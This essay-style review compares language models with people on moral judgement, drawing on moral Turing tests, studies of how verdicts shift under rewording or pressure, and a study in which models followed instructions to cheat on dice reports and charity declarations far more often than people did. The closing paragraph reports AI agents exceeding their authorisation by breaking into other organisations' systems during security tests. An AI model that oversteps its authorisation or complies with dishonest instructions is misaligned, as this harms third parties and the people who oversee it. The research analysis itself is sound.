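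Each participant in Chen and Xie's experiment, and in Hristova and Grinberg's, judged only one agent, so no participant said that the norms for people and machines differ. The differences appear only when researchers compare the answers of different groups. Researchers could instead show the same person both the human and the robot lifeguard and ask her to explain any difference in her verdicts. If she then revises her verdicts to match, the difference was probably a bias even by her own standards. If she says that the robot had time to calculate and the human didn't, an examiner can check whether this is true and whether it would justify expecting more of the robot.

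Until someone offers a good reason to apply different norms to people and machines, an examiner should not tell the judges which agent is the machine. Where there is such a reason, as in the case of the collapsed wall, the judges need to know, and the robot may have to do more than the person did.

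## How language models and people compare in moral judgement and conduct

Most experiments that compare machines with people on moral questions have used language models, the programs behind chatbots, and have asked them to answer in words rather than to act. Hiding who wrote an answer does little harm in these experiments, because a student and a chatbot risk nothing by explaining why robbery is wrong, and a judge can assess either explanation without knowing who wrote it. In the case of the collapsed wall, the judge needed to know which agent could lose a hand.

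### GPT-4 against the best of a class

Aharoni and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic test of either the moral Turing test or its comparative version. They compared GPT-4's answers with the best answers from a class of undergraduates, using ten pairs of passages that explained why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, and five only broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and autonomy.

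Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 299 finished, which is the number given in the paper's abstract. The results come from 286 of them, because the other 13 failed a question that checked their attention or comprehension.

Participants first compared the passages in ten respects, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The table shows how many more pairs the median participant awarded to GPT-4 than to the students.

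| Quality | GPT-4's median lead, out of ten pairs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3 | Yes |
| More rational | 2 | Yes |
| Participant agrees more | 2 | Yes |
| More trustworthy | 1 | Yes |
| More virtuous | 1 | Yes |
| Better person | 1 | Yes |
| Fairer | 1 | Yes |
| Less biased | 0 | No |
| Less emotional | 0 | No |
| More compassionate | 0 | No |

The questions about virtue and about who was the better person are most similar to the one in the comparative test. On the virtue question, participants chose GPT-4 in an average of 1.17 more pairs than they chose the student. This is a lead of about 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 14. For these ten acts, GPT-4 would therefore pass the test on the aggregate reading even with a margin of zero.

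GPT-4 did not meet the every-case reading if one adverse verdict is enough to fail. The paper's rank statistics would be zero if nobody had favoured the students overall, but they are well above zero even for intelligence, so some participants must have chosen the student in at least one pair. With 286 judges, an equally good human would almost certainly have failed too. A fairer test would be whether a majority preferred the student in any pair, but Aharoni and colleagues report only totals across the pairs. Averaged over all ten qualities, GPT-4's median lead was 0.9 out of the five moral wrongs and 0.4 out of the five breaches of convention, so a majority could easily have preferred the student in one or two pairs.

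Participants then learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and tried to pick it out. Their success rate averaged 71 percent and ranged from 58 percent for a passage about setting a fire to 82 percent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. They did significantly better than chance in nine of the ten pairs, so GPT-4 failed the version of the test that asks judges to identify the machine.

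Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 because its passages seemed better, much as the delivery robot gave itself away by returning every wallet. I doubt this, because GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention, yet participants identified it slightly less often for moral wrongs (70 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent). Style seems a better explanation. About 70 percent of participants said that the passages differed in word choice, and just as many mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

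Style may also have raised GPT-4's ratings, since a longer and more polished answer can seem more intelligent without being morally better. GPT-4's largest lead was on intelligence, and it had no significant lead on compassion. Participants said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, even though they had just preferred GPT-4's answers.

### A famous ethicist and ordinary people

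A class of beginners is a fairly low standard. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues set a higher one by comparing GPT-4o with the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah. But they averaged the ratings over 50 dilemmas, so the results can support the claim that GPT-4o meets the requirement only if the requirement is about aggregate performance.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003, with 30 ordinary people. The models and participants responded to 60 scenarios and justified their answers. Another 153 people judged the answers and earned five cents each time they correctly identified the author. The paper came out in August 2026, but both models are older than GPT-4, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

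Judges identified the author 64 percent of the time when the model was davinci-002 and 71 percent when it was davinci-003, so the more advanced model was no harder to recognise. On scenarios without moral stakes, judges agreed more with the people. On dilemmas like the footbridge, where the agent has to harm someone with his own hands, they agreed more with the models, though the difference was significant only for davinci-003. On less personal dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley with a switch, there was no significant difference. These are again aggregate results, and the lack of a significant difference on less personal dilemmas doesn't show that the models were as good as people.

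Davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing one person to save several, as in the footbridge dilemma, less often than the human participants did. Judges also tended to disagree with answers that used the vocabulary of costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save". This suggests that the models did not win on the footbridge dilemma by counting lives.

Garcia and colleagues also found that judges agreed less with answers they *believed* a machine had written, whoever the real author was. They call this an anti-AI bias, and if they are right, it is a strong argument for blinding. But the judges guessed the author themselves, so disliking an answer could have led them to think a machine wrote it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by labelling answers "human" or "AI" at random and checking whether the label changes how many people agree.

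### Picking out the facts that matter

A textbook moral dilemma contains few irrelevant details. If it mentions five workers, a trolley and a man on a bridge, the reader knows that all of them matter. In everyday life, people have to pick out the relevant details themselves. A receptionist, for example, may have to notice that a quiet man by the window has stopped sweating and started to shiver while a dozen other people talk to her about parking. Kilov and colleagues suspected that textbook dilemmas make language models look better at moral judgement than they are, and ran two experiments to test this.

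One study compared people's moral reasoning with that of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Models and people read 12 cases, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why those features mattered, reached a conclusion and noted what other information would be useful. In each experiment, nearly 600 members of the public compared the answers two at a time.

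The first experiment used published cases, and the second used new ones based on everyday narratives, with irrelevant details left in and morally loaded words taken out. Kilov and colleagues report each model's performance relative to the human answers as a difference in log-odds, *β*, which gives the model a 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) chance of beating a human answer. The table shows this chance for the task of identifying relevant features, wherever the difference was significant.

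| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks when given the published cases. On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse at identifying what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting it. If the requirement is read as applying to aggregate performance, these models fell short of people in part of moral judgement. A model that does worse overall must also have done worse in at least one case.

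The irrelevant details may not explain the whole change. The models could have seen the published cases in training, and the raters were mostly from North America in the first experiment and the United Kingdom in the second. GPT-4o also rewrote the new cases for the researchers, which might have made them easier for GPT-4o to read. Even so, the second experiment is a better guide than the first to using a model at a hospital desk, because patients include irrelevant details.

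The human answers in both experiments were better than typical. For each published case, Kilov and colleagues chose the best of four to six answers from members of the public. In the second experiment, they also chose the best of three answers from professional moral philosophers for each case. The raters did not find the philosophers significantly better than the public on any task.

Philosophers may have no special skill with everyday problems, or they may have skill that the raters couldn't see. The second possibility would strengthen Marcus's objection to letting casual raters judge Appiah.

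### Whether a verdict survives retelling

These comparisons usually give each model one version of each case. A model that does well on that version might reach a different verdict on the same story told another way.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault, then changed either the story or the instructions and asked again.

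| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence of self-criticism, self-defence or other people's opinions | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions came in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55% |

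The models changed about 8 percent of their verdicts when they read exactly the same text again, and trivial edits did not raise that rate. Retelling a dispute from another point of view raised it to about 24 percent. If an examiner chose ten of these disputes at random and retold each from another point of view, the chance that all ten verdicts would stay the same would be 0.757¹⁰, or about 6 percent.

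One man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four gave the verdict that he was at fault.

Some of these changes are defensible. A man who is sure he did nothing wrong may well have been more overbearing than one who wonders whether he did, and when a case is close, either verdict could be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts of "no one at fault" were far less stable than verdicts that blamed the other person. A change of verdict is harder to defend when it happens because the story says "he" instead of "I".

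The effect of the instructions matters more for testing. In a balanced sample of cases, the models blamed the narrator 38 percent of the time when they had to choose a verdict, but only 9 percent of the time when they were given just the story and another model classified their replies. In the second case, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A model could therefore pass a test of fair judgement that asks for verdicts, yet reassure nearly everyone who confides in it.

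Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking, 19 percent of verdicts changed.

To put pressure on models more directly, Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models a choice between two answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, without saying why. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four versions of Llama, two versions of Qwen3, and Mistral-24B.

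On factual questions, the models corrected 40 percent of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 32 percent of their right ones under misleading pressure. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

I don't think the results establish this. An answer counted as right if it matched the one given in a published set of moral questions, and before any pressure the models' answers matched only 50.3 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. If a model's right answers are lucky guesses, there is no reason to expect it to keep them under pressure more often than its wrong ones. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6 percent, which suggests there may be a problem with the questions or their format.

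The results are better evidence that many models give up a moral answer easily. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 percent of its right answers, while GPT-4o abandoned 13 percent. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average share abandoned from 37 to 51 percent. Telling them to judge independently lowered it to 16 percent, but also made them ignore helpful pressure about as often as misleading pressure.

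Neither experiment included people, so neither can show that models are less moral than a human, however that requirement is interpreted. People also change their answers under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judging the lengths of lines gave an obviously wrong answer in about a third of the trials in which everyone else in the room had given it. Changes in wording sway people too, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people the same disputes and pressure, using different people for each version so that nobody remembered an earlier answer.

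### Similar verdicts for different reasons

A model can also agree with people about whether someone behaved well but disagree about that person's motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor and fraudulent billing. In different versions, the doctor kept quiet or reported the fraud to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b rated the doctor's character and motives, and the study compared their ratings with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people.

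People and models ranked the doctor's character similarly across the four versions, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 for the smaller group. However, a correlation over four averages can be high even when the ratings differ substantially. Llama's was 0.92, even though the model rated the doctor almost identically for staying silent and for going to the press.

People and models differed more in the motives they attributed to the doctor. People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no more motivated to help others than one who kept quiet, but all five models rated the doctor who reported it higher on this motive, by 0.7 to 3.5 points on a six-point scale. People also rated the doctor who reported it as more hostile towards colleagues, by about 0.7 points, while the models' ratings changed only slightly and inconsistently.

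Wu and Dreher wanted to know whether models could stand in for human participants, so they measured how closely the models resembled people, not how well the models judged. The doctor is fictional, so there are no real motives to judge correctly. If people are unfairly suspicious of whistleblowers, a hospital might do better to have a model review their complaints, but it might do worse if some complaints really are malicious.

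*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also measured how closely models' judgements resemble people's, using 1,618 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit discussion and ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families. The researchers asked each model for as many judgements of a dilemma as people had given, then compared the proportions of judgements that the behaviour was acceptable. The GPT models came closest, with an average difference of 25 percentage points. The difference rose to about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided, because the models usually gave the same verdict each time.

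The models' reasons also covered a narrower range of values than people's. The ten most common values in the models' reasons, including autonomy and care, made up 82 percent of all mentions of values, compared with 35 percent for the ten most common in people's reasons. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of mentions in the models' reasons and less than 6 percent in people's.

This comparison measures one model against a crowd, which is a strange standard for a single adviser. A friend who gives the same advice every time isn't less moral than thirty strangers who disagree. A model's narrow range of answers becomes a problem when it replaces many advisers at once, because its errors then tend to occur together across the people it advises, as they do when many hospitals share the same triage software.

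### Following instructions to cheat

Giving good advice is poor evidence that a model will behave well. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison of conduct among these studies, because people and models received the same instructions and could follow them or not.

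In the main task, someone sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a reported six. The experiment had three steps:

1. 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. Some asked for honest reports, and some asked the agent to cheat as much as possible.
2. Another 975 people acted as agents, with a financial incentive to do as the instructions said.
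3. GPT-4 acted on the instructions too. The researchers later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

Almost all the people and models followed instructions to report honestly. When told to cheat fully, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent, but many people still reported honestly and lost money as a result.

A second task had a more obvious victim. Agents declared someone's earnings, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so declaring nothing deprived the charity of money. The models cheated less in this task than in the dice task, but still more than people did. Across the two tasks, people followed roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models followed roughly 60 to 95 percent.

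The models are compared with ordinary Americans recruited online and paid to obey, so the moral standard is not especially high. When instructed to cheat, the models fail the requirement on its aggregate reading. Even on the figures most favourable to them, 60 percent for the models and 40 percent for people, the difference is 20 percentage points, twice the margin in the earlier example of a non-inferiority test. They also fail on the every-case reading.

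But an examiner who included all the instructions could reach the opposite result. Only 55 of the 390 instructions written for machines in the dice task, about 14 percent, asked for full cheating. If people and models behaved alike on the rest, a 20-point gap on the dishonest instructions would shrink to about 3 points overall, and even the widest gap, between 95 percent and 25, would shrink to just under 10. Because most people don't ask for cheating, a model that cheats nearly every time someone asks could still pass a large enough test with a ten-point margin.

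These results also complicate the hope that machines will behave better because they lack human vices. DeBaets expected programmers to be able to keep greed out of a machine. The models had nothing to gain from a false report, but they followed instructions that served other people's greed. Many of the human agents refused, even though they did stand to gain.

Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the models from cheating by adding warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. In the dice task, any one of these warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions. A company can't easily write such a prohibition for every kind of fraud its customers might think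 of.

The way people give instructions matters too. In two further experiments, which used simple programs instead of language models, about 95 percent of participants who reported their own rolls were honest. About 75 percent asked for honesty when they had to tell the program exactly what to report for each roll, but only about 15 percent did when they could set a dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, so some of these participants asked for only a little. A firm that replaced self-reporting with the dial would get far more dishonest reports. Comparing only the program with a human assistant would not reveal the reason, which is that the program does what its users ask and the dial lets them ask for dishonesty without spelling it out.

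No model in these comparisons has been shown to meet the every-case reading of the requirement, and the newest models date from 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that more capable AI agents had exceeded their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Nobody gave people the same tasks and access, so these incidents are evidence that the agents behaved badly, but not that they behaved worse than humans would have.
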